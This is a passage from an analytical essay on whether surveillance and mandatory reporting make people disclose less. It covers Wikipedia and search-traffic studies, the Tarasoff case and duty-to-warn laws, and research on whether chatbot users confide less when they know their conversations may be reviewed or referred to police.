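Fading news interest is probably the most serious rival explanation. On 15 April 2013, seven weeks before Snowden's disclosures, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. An attack like that draws people to articles about terrorism, but their interest fades within weeks. Extra views in April and May would raise the end of the "before" line, which would make the line steeper and the fall in June larger even if the disclosures had no effect on readers. Articles about bridges and ports would not show this pattern, so the infrastructure group cannot rule this explanation out.

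The academic calendar could also contribute to the decline, because students use Wikipedia heavily and many finish their courses in May or June. Penney had only 17 months of data from before the disclosures, including one June, which is too little to estimate a seasonal pattern. Comparison with the site-wide figures adjusts for a summer decline that affects all subjects equally, but not for a larger decline in subjects that teachers assign.

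Changes in who uses the site, or how they use it, can also be mistaken for fear. Readers may switch from computers to phones, which lowers the count if phone views are not recorded, or they may find their answer on the search engine's own page and never click through. Penney's data did not include the country each view came from, so he could not check whether Americans reacted differently from readers in other countries. He also could not see whether people who avoided Wikipedia read the same facts elsewhere.

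The size of the long-term effect is itself a reason to doubt it. If the earlier rise had continued, the 47 articles would have had about 3.5 million views in August 2014, but the fitted line gives about 1.9 million. Taken literally, these figures mean that surveillance had driven away nearly half the expected readers after 14 months and was still driving away more. It is more plausible that the earlier rise would have ended anyway.

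Placebo tests would help settle this. A researcher could run the same regression for every month in a longer series, each time treating that month as the date of the disclosures. If falls of 10% beyond the site's average were common in months without news about surveillance, the fall in June 2013 would mean little. Daily counts would also help, because the first stories appeared on 6 June and the end of a school year would not produce a break on that exact date.

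### Which searches fell

An earlier, similar study, Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google Trends, a public index of what people search for. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, and others were more personal. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was.

According to Penney, searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5%. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the statistics blog StatsChat checked the study and found a "small but definite" change in the United States but not in other countries. It called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

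Even a small change in searches is of some interest, because there were good reasons to expect none. In a note published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker acknowledged many reasons the disclosures might not have affected searches, including that few people may have been interested in the disclosures.

Google Trends reports each term's share of all searches, rescaled from 0 to 100, so the index can fall even when the number of searches for a term does not. If searches for "dirty bomb" stay constant while all other searching grows by 5%, the term's share falls by nearly 5%, which is about the size of the reported effect. Comparison with neutral terms corrects for this only if interest in both kinds of term would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The data also ended in mid-December 2013 and could not show whether people had moved their sensitive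 searches to another search engine.

Which searches people cut back on is more informative than the average drop. Priceonomics reports that users in other countries made fewer personally sensitive searches, such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. The American pattern fits fear of the state better than general embarrassment, since the NSA presumably cares more about searches for bombs than searches for escorts. The pattern abroad fits Solove's account better. But with so many terms, countries and kinds of sensitivity, some of these differences will appear by chance.

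### Speaking in front of other people

Someone who comments on a political post has to think about friends, relatives and strangers as well as a possible watcher, so they face more pressure to conform than a Wikipedia reader, whose only audience is the possible watcher.

In a 2016 experiment on this question, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitors what people do online, showed them an invented Facebook post about a political subject, and asked how willing they would be to respond to it. She started from the spiral of silence, the theory that people who believe they hold a minority view keep it to themselves. Wayne State's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes the study as examining how surveillance changes that tendency.

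The reminder mainly affected people who considered the surveillance justified, who became less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. This fits poorly with the deterrence account, because people who trust the government with their data should fear punishment least. It fits the conformity account, in which the people most inclined to accept authority also adapt to it most readily. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence of cause than the traffic studies. But they reported what they would do about an invented post, and effects found only in particular groups are often harder to replicate than overall effects.

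Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Saha (2025) reports in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* that some participants in his research, who knew he was monitoring their social media use, posted less often, showed less emotion and chose more "appropriate" language. They had nothing to fear from the police, so Schauer's account hardly applies to them. In a 2013 experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people behave more conventionally. But they warned that participants had chosen whether to accept publicity, and that those who accepted it may already have been inclined to follow social norms.

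### Whose watching matters

Nearly all of this evidence concerns governments or researchers. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, also asked about companies. In March 2014, he asked 1,212 American internet users how they would change their behaviour in each of several imagined situations.

| Imagined situation | More careful about what they say online | More careful about what they search for | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics |
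|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a personal legal notice about something posted | 81% | 59% | 75% |
| Government surveillance | 78% | 78% | 62% |
| Seeing a friend's post about receiving a legal notice | 76% | 77% | Not reported |
| A vague law against cyberbullying | 69% | No figure given | 39% |
| Surveillance by an internet company | 61% | 65% | Not reported |

Monitoring by companies worried people less than monitoring by the government, by 17 percentage points for speech and 13 for searches. Penney suggests that respondents saw companies as pursuing narrow commercial interests and the state as more powerful. Still, about six in ten said monitoring by a company would make them more careful.

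Hearing about a friend's notice affected people's speech nearly as much as receiving one themselves, and it affected their searching more. Penney attributes the larger effect on searching to the friend's notice being about illegal downloads, which people find by searching. If that is right, people infer from a case which activity is dangerous and become careful about that activity. After the arrests of Darren Zhou and Carli Heller, users would then become wary of writing about violence, but perhaps keep asking about their health as before.

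These percentages are weak evidence of how much people would actually hold back. The question was hypothetical, so respondents had nothing to lose by their answers, and many people will agree that they would be "more careful" just because it sounds sensible. The respondents were volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and they answered nine months after the Snowden leaks, when the NSA was still in the news. The ranking of the situations is more trustworthy than the percentages because the same people judged all of them, though they may have exaggerated the difference between a company and the government because the two questions were worded almost identically.

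Penney also found that younger people and those who had followed the news about the NSA would hold back slightly more under government surveillance. Women were somewhat more likely than men to become careful about what they said under a company's surveillance, but not under the government's. All these associations were weak, mostly below 0.2 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The link with news may also exist because people who already distrust surveillance have more reason to read about it.

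Rules and threats did not always reduce speech. 15% of respondents said that a legal notice would make them more likely to repost the material it targeted. Men were more likely than women to say that the cyberbullying law would make them share less, and Penney suggests that the law might encourage women to share more by protecting them from harassment. That benefit does not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, where no other user can harass anyone.

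### How long the effect lasts

The studies disagree on how long the effect lasts. Penney's Wikipedia data show a decline still under way 14 months after the disclosures, if the Hamas article is excluded. Sören Preibusch examined Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser built for anonymity. He found that people changed their behaviour at once but that the change "faded quickly". His data began in May 2013, which left little time before the disclosures to establish what was normal, and ended in January 2014.

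People may get used to surveillance. They may also keep avoiding a subject out of habit after forgetting why they began. This would appear as a lasting effect in a study of traffic, but a survey would probably miss it. Surveillance that people never notice is less likely to affect their habits than surveillance that is repeatedly in the news.

News of chatbot monitoring keeps recurring, whereas Snowden's disclosures were one large shock. Each arrest based on a chat reminds users that someone may read theirs. If each reminder has a small effect that fades in a month, frequent cases could keep some users permanently cautious.

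### From search boxes to chatbots

A chatbot company's monitoring has a reach similar to the NSA's. Cheon and colleagues point out that a warrant requires prior suspicion, whereas a provider that refers users on its own initiative searches for suspicious conversations using its own criteria. Any user may therefore wonder whether the system has flagged her.

Several differences could make the effect larger for chatbots than for Wikipedia. A page view shows that someone was curious about dirty bombs, but a long conversation can show why, in the user's own words and with their name on the account, so the user has more to lose. The companies do not disclose which facts lead to a referral, and according to Schauer, that kind of uncertainty makes people avoid even permitted speech. A reader who avoids Wikipedia can find the same facts in a book, but a person who has nobody else to tell cannot easily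 replace the conversation.

Other differences point towards a smaller effect. The watcher is a company, which people say they mind less, though a referral to the police may erase that distinction. Users also get an answer they want immediately, even at night, as the readers of the Hamas article did. And the chatbot is patient and friendly, so users may forget about the reviewers.

Referrals are also extremely rare. OpenAI makes about 800 a year among close to a billion weekly users, so the average user's yearly chance of being referred is less than one in a million. In Schauer's terms, someone who would pay a million dollars to avoid a police visit faces an expected cost of about 80 cents a year, which should not deter them from asking anything useful. But the risk is very uneven. If all 800 referrals came from one million users who write about violence (an invented number), each of those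 users would have a one in 1,250 chance of being referred, and the expected cost would be $800. People who calculated correctly would then stay silent only about violence, and they would include crime writers and people frightened by their own violent thoughts. Few users calculate, however. Most have never seen the number of referrals, and they remember a vivid arrest more easily than the many accounts where nothing happened.

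In the invented example of 400 people in danger, monitoring helped more of them than an unmonitored chatbot did as long as more than two thirds kept confiding. If 10% fell silent, roughly the Wikipedia drop that Penney attributes to surveillance, monitoring would still help 54 people instead of 40. But people in danger may not react like the average Wikipedia reader. Someone who is thinking about violence has more reason than most to fear a report, and if 40% of such people fell silent, monitoring would help only 36.

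A provider could look for a chilling effect in its own records by comparing the share of conversations about suicide or violence before and after a publicised arrest, and between places where the case was prominent and places where few people heard of it. This would require classifying private conversations, which is itself a kind of monitoring that users may object to. The provider would also have to allow for new versions of the model, which change how people use it, and for the many users who join every month.

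The conformity account predicts that users will keep talking but choose milder words, and counting conversations would not detect that change. The man who pictures an attack on his manager might write only that work is stressful, and nothing in that message would lead a classifier to flag him.

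## Do people confide less in professionals who may have to report them?

If the man who pictures attacking his manager tells a therapist only that work is stressful, she can ask what he means. She may then learn about the imagined attack and face much the same choice as a chatbot company's reviewer. Her job is to help him, but she may have to report him. Therapists and doctors have worked under such rules for decades, so their patients offer the best evidence on whether people keep confiding in a listener who may report them.

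### The Tarasoff case

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, an outpatient named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed to a mental hospital for observation, and the psychologist asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to destroy the therapy notes and take no further steps to confine him.

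Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home. Poddar killed her in October, shortly after she came back, and her parents sued.

The court first ruled for them in 1974, describing a duty to warn. In 1976 it replaced that decision with one that described a duty to protect. Under the 1976 rule, a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if she concludes, or by the standards of her profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. She might warn the victim, call the police or do something else, depending on the case.

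Lawyers and psychiatrists still disagree about how much the new wording changed. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* calls it rhetorical and misleading, arguing that the court actually created a new exception to confidentiality. *Back to the Past in California* calls the duty to warn a common misreading of the case. The wording matters to patients because a therapist can sometimes meet a duty to protect without telling anyone outside the clinic, for instance by persuading the patient to enter hospital.

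People generally have no duty to control someone else or to warn those he endangers. The majority made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with her patient, and it cited earlier cases requiring doctors to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. The judges accepted that therapists often predict violence wrongly, so they required only ordinary professional skill, and they considered some unnecessary warnings acceptable for the sake of saving lives. Their best-known sentence is "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but they also recognised that therapy encourages patients to voice threats, few of which they carry out, and said that therapists should not report threats routinely.

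Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He thought holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark dissented and predicted that the duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He expected some dangerous people to avoid treatment and others to withhold information from their therapists. He argued that treatment would also fail once a therapist had betrayed a patient's trust. Because far more patients make threats than carry them out, the duty would harm many patients who were not dangerous. He also expected therapists who feared lawsuits to issue warnings or commit patients whenever they were in doubt.

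New York's experience gives that last prediction some support. A 2013 law requires mental health providers to report people "likely" to cause harm, and it put about 75,000 people in a state database, according to MDedge. Only a small fraction of them could have been about to attack anyone.

The psychologist did break confidence, although the case is usually described as one about secrecy. He told the police, who let Poddar go, but the information never reached the only person who could have used it to stay away from him. Jane Doe's complaint against OpenAI similarly alleges that the company failed to warn the people her stalker had named.

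### Promises with and without exceptions

Clark's first two predictions, that people would stay away or hold back, are the easiest to test. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) describes a randomised experiment with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of a visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention confidentiality. The students then said anonymously what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

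A promise of either kind raised the share willing to talk about sex, drugs or their mental health from 39% to 46.5%. The effect on return visits was larger.

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Confidential without exception | 72% |

About one-seventh fewer students would return to a doctor who explained the exceptions to confidentiality than to one who promised complete secrecy. But more would return to the doctor who explained the exceptions than to one who said nothing about confidentiality. This nine-point difference is less certain because, with fewer than 200 students in each group, its margin of error is about ten points.

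Even when promised confidentiality, more than half the students would not discuss sensitive subjects, so worry about confidentiality was only one of the things holding them back. The students were also responding to a recording, and a teenager who says she would return to the doctor in it may never make an appointment with a real one. Very few of these students can have been hiding anything that a doctor would have to report.

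In 1999, Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin (*Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, 2002). They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using all the clinic's sexual health services, stop using some of them, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases.

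The rule in the survey covered only contraceptives, and the questionnaire said so clearly. Yet 11% of the girls said they would put off or give up tests and treatment for infections, which the clinic would still have kept confidential. A reporting rule can therefore discourage people from talking about matters it does not cover, either because they misunderstand it or because they no longer trust the listener.

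The 59% combines girls who would stop going altogether with girls who would only delay a test, and all of them had an obvious reason to object to the rule. The results of a later national survey seem less alarming. MDedge reports that most of the 1,526 girls surveyed at publicly funded clinics in 33 states said they would keep using the clinic or buy contraceptives such as condoms over the counter. About 60% said their parents already knew they went there, so notification would reveal nothing new. However, a girl who buys condoms to avoid the clinic has still stopped confiding in it, so the two surveys conflict less than they appear to.

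### When a disclosure leads to a criminal investigation

The students and the girls at the clinics risked angering a parent, while a man who tells a psychiatrist that he has molested a child risks prison. His position is closer than theirs to that of a ChatGPT user who writes about violence.

In 1964, Maryland began requiring psychiatrists to report abuse they suspected after seeing a child. It extended the duty in 1988 to what adult patients disclosed during therapy, and in 1989 to what they disclosed at a first assessment. *Mandatory Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse* (Berlin, 2014) describes the effect on a clinic for sexual disorders at Johns Hopkins University, which Berlin and two colleagues first studied in 1991.

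In the ten years before the 1989 change, 73 men unknown to the police sought treatment at the clinic over possible child sexual abuse. One admitted that he had touched a child's upper thigh and felt aroused, which allowed staff to draw up a plan to prevent anything worse. After the change, the clinic had to tell patients about the reporting rule before they spoke. The number of such men coming forward fell to nearly zero, as did reportable disclosures by patients in therapy.

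The fall from about seven men a year to almost none is too large to be chance. It also closely fits Clark's prediction, since the men either stayed away or kept quiet. Berlin told the Los Angeles Times that the law led to fewer abused children being identified, the opposite of its purpose.

But the study covers only one clinic, with no comparison clinic in a state whose law had stayed the same. Some of the men may also have found another way to get help. *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991) describes a memo about the new rule circulated by a prominent, unnamed Maryland psychiatrist. The memo advised people who had molested children to see a lawyer first. The lawyer could refer them for evaluation, and attorney-client privilege would then protect what they disclosed. A patient who took this advice would not be counted among the men who came on their own, even though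 he was getting treatment.

Berlin also notes that, when he wrote, psychiatrists in most states did not have to report patients who had viewed child sexual abuse images online, and some of these people sought treatment. He believes they would have stayed away if the law had required a report. He cites a survey of 193 people with a sexual attraction to children, many of whom had never sought treatment. In it, 57% feared that a professional would not keep their feelings confidential, but 85% thought a professional would misunderstand them. Abolishing the duty to report would remove only the fear about confidentiality.

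Berlin objects to mandatory reporting of adults who report themselves, because a psychiatrist "cannot report what they do not know". He does not want to abolish mandatory reporting in general, which he says has helped many child victims. Germany instead invites people attracted to children into treatment through public announcements, and has no duty to report them.

American therapists have often made their own exceptions to reporting laws. *Child Abuse Reporting Laws* (Appelbaum, 1999) cites a review of twelve studies in which an average of 40% of psychologists admitted that they had failed to report at least one suspected case. They were more likely to report severe or recent abuse, and less likely to report when they thought an investigation would do more harm than good. Appelbaum favours considering laws that would let therapists who treat past abusers decide for themselves whether to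 report. Such discretion might bring some patients back, but patients would have to trust the therapist's judgment before confiding, and frightened patients may assume they will be reported.

### Why patients hide suicidal thoughts

A patient who tells a doctor that he wants to die may fear losing his freedom, even though he has committed no crime. In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues (2019) looked for people in one Washington State health system who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found 42 eligible people, 26 of whom agreed to an interview, according to Psychiatric News (2018).

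Some of the 26 had not been having suicidal thoughts when they filled in the form. Others had hidden them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy, according to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's (2019) summary of the interviews. A researcher who counted every later suicide attempt as a case of concealment would therefore exaggerate the effect of fear, because no promise of confidentiality could have revealed a crisis that began after the appointment. The forms came from many kinds of health visits, so the study is not specifically about therapists.

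In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) questioned 66 clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent said they were afraid of the practical consequences, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist reduced or controlled the threat of hospitalisation. Because everyone in the sample had concealed suicidal thoughts, the study shows why people hide them but not how many do.

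Other surveys suggest that many patients hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites earlier work by the same researchers in which 31% of patients had misled a therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* reports on 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had been in therapy and had experienced suicidal thoughts, 39% of whom had never told their clinician about those thoughts.

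Fear of being reported or locked up cannot explain all of this. Shame may also contribute, as may the way professionals ask. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had recorded suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. They had been willing to record the thoughts, so something about telling another person, or about what that person might do next, stopped them from disclosing them in the interview.

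Blanchard and Farber add that clients may have exaggerated ideas about what would happen if they told the truth. Many people probably don't know that therapists can discuss suicidal thoughts with a patient for months without sending him to hospital. A clear explanation of the real rule could make a client more open if he expects to be hospitalized for mentioning such thoughts.

### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

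Clark predicted that patients would say less and that their silence would lead to more violence. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested the second claim with homicide rates across the United States, using the fact that states adopted different laws at different times. Some states required therapists to act on a serious threat, others only permitted it, and a few had no rule.

Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier version of the research, sets out the method, using data from 1981 to 2003. In simplified form, the model is:

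ln(*homicide rate*) = *αM* + *βD* + controls + state effect + year effect + state trend + error

*M* is 1 in years when a state has a mandatory duty and 0 otherwise, and *D* does the same for a discretionary duty. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana and Vermont. The year effect removes changes that affect the whole country, and the trend allows each state's homicide rate to follow its own course over time. *α* then measures roughly how much a state's homicide rate rose or fell after it adopted a mandatory duty, compared with states that had not changed their law at that time.

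Edwards found that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by about 5%, or 0.4 killings a year per 100,000 people. A discretionary duty had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out harm.

Several checks favour his interpretation. The effect was around seven percentage points larger when he left out killings by strangers, as expected if the law matters mainly when a patient has a particular person in mind. Laws made by courts had about the same effect as those passed by legislatures, which may have been reacting to crime. Homicide did not start to rise before the laws came in. The laws also had almost no detectable relationship with manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so a general rise in crime is a less likely explanation.

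The estimate has had little published scrutiny but is open to serious objections, the first of which is its size. Edwards cites British figures showing that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half for all homicides to rise by 5%. Counting people who avoid treatment because of the law would enlarge the group and reduce the rise needed, but the law would still have to change the behaviour of a great many potential killers, most of whom had probably never heard of *Tarasoff*.

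The duty's effect on homicide is also hard to separate from that of crack cocaine. Edwards counted 32 states that had or probably had a mandatory duty by 2009. Eighteen of them adopted it between 1985 and 1991, as crack spread and drove up homicide much more in some places than in others. Edwards controlled for crack with cocaine arrests and drug deaths, but he had arrest figures only from 1993 and relied on deaths for earlier years. Adding a straight-line trend for each state would not remove the effect of a sudden epidemic either. California adds nothing to the central comparison because its duty predates the data.

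Since Edwards wrote, econometricians have also found that this kind of model can be biased in either direction when places adopt a law at different times and its effect grows over the years. This happens because the model partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. A reanalysis with newer methods would be more useful than further checks of the old kind.

Edwards could not observe patients, so he does not know how the laws would cause extra killings. Patients might avoid therapy or hide violent thoughts, and therapists might turn away risky clients. He cites surveys in which 25% of therapists in 1978 and 60% in 1993 noticed more reluctance among patients. But he warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits.

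Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found that the same laws were associated with about 9% more teenage suicides but no increase among adults. He interprets the teenage result as a sign that the laws change how therapists and patients interact. But it is odd that a rule about threats to other people should affect suicidal teenagers and not suicidal adults. The study also relies on the same variation in state laws, so it is not independent confirmation. Together, the two studies make Clark's prediction plausible but are too weak to establish that duty-to-warn laws cause deaths.

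### When known limits do little damage

Therapists across the United States now explain the limits of confidentiality to new clients, and most clients still talk, although one legal commentator, quoted by Edwards, predicted in 1976 that *Tarasoff* would mean the "end of effective psychotherapy". Three quarters of the therapists in the 1978 survey had not noticed clients becoming more reluctant to discuss violence, even though the therapists had a reason to report such reluctance.

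Part of the explanation is that confidentiality was never absolute. California's evidence law already made an exception for dangerous patients before *Tarasoff*, and the American Medical Association's 1957 ethical principles allowed doctors to break confidence when necessary to protect the community. The duty also had some of its intended effect, making professionals more aware of the risk factors for violence, according to *The Duty to Protect*.

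Most patients also have little to fear from reporting rules. Someone who comes to therapy about a divorce and has no plans to kill anyone can learn that the therapist must act on a serious threat to kill and still talk as freely as before. Vague limits on confidentiality may do more harm than clear ones. The students in Ford's experiment responded better to a doctor who explained the exceptions than to one who left them unclear, and the clients in Blanchard and Farber's study might have said more if they had known what would put them in hospital.

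But this evidence comes mostly from people who were never likely to be reported. The men in Maryland also heard a clear explanation, and nearly all of them kept silent because it applied to them. A reporting rule can therefore have little effect on ordinary therapy while driving away the few people it was meant to identify, and a survey of average patients would not detect this.

### How much silence would cancel the benefit?

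A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how much silence a reporting rule can cause before it does more harm than good. Take a group of dangerous people who would all confide in a listener who kept everything secret. Let *b* be the share of them whom confidential help would stop from doing harm. Let *r* be the share of disclosed cases in which harm is averted if the listener reports, including any help she still manages to give. Finally, let *c* be the share who stop disclosing because of the rule. Reporting prevents more harm only if

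(1 − *c*)*r* > *b*

so the break-even point is *c* = 1 − *b*/*r*.

Suppose reporting stops half of the dangerous people who confide (*r* = 0.5) and confidential help stops a fifth (*b* = 0.2). Out of 100 dangerous people, confidential help stops 20. Reporting stops 50 if everybody still confides, 35 if 30% fall silent, and 20 if 60% do. The break-even *c* is therefore 0.6, and confidentiality is safer if a larger share falls silent.

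| Harm averted by reporting, *r* | Harm averted by confidential help, *b* | Share who can fall silent before reporting does worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

The earlier example of 400 people who confide in a chatbot uses the same calculation, with *b* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.15, so monitoring no longer had a net benefit once a third of them stopped confiding.

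The clinical studies are consistent with almost any value of *c*. If dangerous people reacted to the mention of exceptions as Ford's students did, about 14% of disclosures would be lost, and reporting would stop 43 people out of 100, compared with 20 under the other policy. If they reacted as Reddy's girls said they would, 59% would be lost and the two policies would be practically equal. If they reacted like the men in Maryland, reporting would stop almost nobody. The Maryland men most closely resemble dangerous people, but they faced punishment for something they had already done. A man who has only thought about violence has less to confess, and may also partly hope that someone will stop him.

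No one knows *r* or *b* either. Poddar's case shows how *r* can fall, since a report achieves little if officers talk to a man briefly and send him home. The value of *b* depends on how well therapy prevents violence, which is hard to measure for the same reason as the number of attacks a referral prevents.

Therapists also don't report every dangerous person who confides in them. If a therapist reports a share *q* of them and treats the rest confidentially, the condition becomes

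(1 − *c*)(*qr* + (1 − *q*)*b*) > *b*

With the same *r* and *b*, and *q* = 0.2, reporting does better only if fewer than 23% fall silent. A therapist who rarely reports should frighten away fewer people, however, which weakens the case this threshold seems to make for reporting everybody. She can also choose the cases in which a report is most likely to help, which raises *r*. So whether selective reporting works better than a strict rule depends on whether patients notice and believe that she is selective.

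The model treats a patient who comes to therapy but hides his plan as getting no help, which is too pessimistic, because treatment for his drinking or depression might still make him less dangerous. Its largest omission is the harmless people who also keep quiet. Suppose that for each of the 100 dangerous people, 200 others have violent thoughts but would never act on them, and that a reporting rule deters 10% of these 20,000 from mentioning the thoughts. If 30% of the dangerous people also keep quiet, the rule stops 15 more people from doing harm than secrecy would, but it silences 2,000 harmless people, or about 133 for each additional dangerous person stopped.

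Some of the 2,000 would lose very little, but others would lose treatment they badly need. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the subject of PLUS's *Tarasoff, Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder, and the Duty to Warn* (2026), can have repeated, unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love. These thoughts horrify them, and they are very unlikely to act on them. A therapist who knows the disorder will recognise this quickly, but only if the patient dares to describe the thoughts.

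## Do people tell chatbots less when they know the chats are monitored?

A person who has unwanted thoughts of hurting someone may be too frightened to tell a therapist and may tell a chatbot instead, partly because no human seems to be there. Anyone who learns that a reviewer may read the conversation has a reason to withhold such thoughts.

### Why people open up to machines

In an experiment published in 2014, Gale Lucas and her colleagues tested how much the apparent absence of a human matters. Participants talked with a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen that asked how well they slept and what they were most proud of. *It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues from the same year, describes the set-up. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the figure, and others that it was controlled by someone in another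 room who could see and hear them. In reality, a person controlled the figure in some interviews and software did so in the rest, whatever the participants had been told.

People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged. They scored 16.5 on a questionnaire about this fear, against 18.6 for the other group, a modest gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. They also did somewhat less to present themselves in a good light. Who really controlled the figure made no detectable difference to either measure. *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2025) also reports that people in the computer group showed their sadness more intensely and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. One participant in the other group complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't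 there."

Human review of chats resembles the puppet condition, because the user talks to a machine but believes a person may be watching. The experiment suggests that this belief alone makes people more guarded, and that review they don't know about would not have this effect.

A reviewer reads a conversation later, if at all, which may inhibit people less than a live listener in the next room does. Gratch and colleagues cite survey research in which people answered more honestly when they sealed their answers in an envelope, out of the interviewer's sight, though they knew someone would eventually read them. However, a reviewer can call the police, whereas the listener in the experiment could do little worse than think badly of a participant.

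Exclusions also make the result less secure. The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, partly because they left out everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the figure. Excluding people for what they came to believe can undo the benefit of random assignment, because those excluded from one group may differ from those excluded from the other.

Soldiers can face consequences for answering questions about their mental health honestly. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, and analysed the answers of 24. Each soldier answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on an official form that goes into the military health record, and again on an anonymous version of the form. They also answered aloud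 to a virtual interviewer, after being told that nobody would observe the interview. The soldiers reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. In a second, larger sample, the difference between the interviewer and the anonymous form was not quite statistically significant. The interview always came after the anonymous form and worded the questions a little differently, which may explain some of the increase in reported symptoms.

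The comparison between anonymous and named forms bears more directly on monitoring. Lucas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which soldiers who filled in the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as soldiers normally did under their own names. If the anonymous answers were true, soldiers left out between half and three quarters of their symptoms when an answer could damage their careers.

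Some participants in recent chatbot studies also said it was easier to open up when they weren't talking to a person. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of fifteen said this was because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. However, some participants gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to a human listener. Users of a health-coaching system in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) wrote about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and one said this was easier because the system was "not an actual person".

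For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had felt that a chatbot showed them empathy. Almost all said they shared more when they perceived empathy, even though almost all called it a simulation. A few assumed that a company offering an empathic chatbot would also protect their data better, so a warm tone can mislead users about who may read what they write.

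### What users know about monitoring

In June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and before Darren Zhou's arrest became public, the search company DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults. According to its *Survey*, 32% of those who used AI had told it something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. This is a broad measure of secrecy, since someone who asked a chatbot about a rash and didn't mention it to a colleague could truthfully say yes.

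Only 25% of respondents knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats. The survey also covered five other facts, including that a company's employees can review conversations. Since 43% of respondents knew none of the six, at least that many didn't know about human review. The survey didn't cover whether people knew that companies scan chats for danger or report users to the police on their own initiative, so it doesn't measure how many people know about safety monitoring.

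DuckDuckGo promotes its own private chat service in the same article, and it gains when people worry about its competitors. It surveyed an online panel and did not weight the results. Independent researchers reached similar conclusions with a weaker sample. For *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users they found through social media, friends and colleagues. The respondents were moderately concerned about privacy and few read privacy policies, but they were very reluctant to share credit card and Social Security numbers.

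This reluctance does not extend to everything sensitive. Most of the people Tran and colleagues surveyed called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet some had asked ChatGPT about their health, 35% had used it for personal finances and 13% for legal guidance. A credit card number is easy to recognise as private and seldom helps the chatbot answer, but it is harder to ask about a debt without describing it.

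### What users say would make them more willing

Kwesi and colleagues recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant rated four of nine privacy and security controls on how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot for such conversations and how protected they would feel. The table compares some of the controls with the ability to delete a single conversation. An odds ratio below 1 means participants tended to rate the control lower than deletion.

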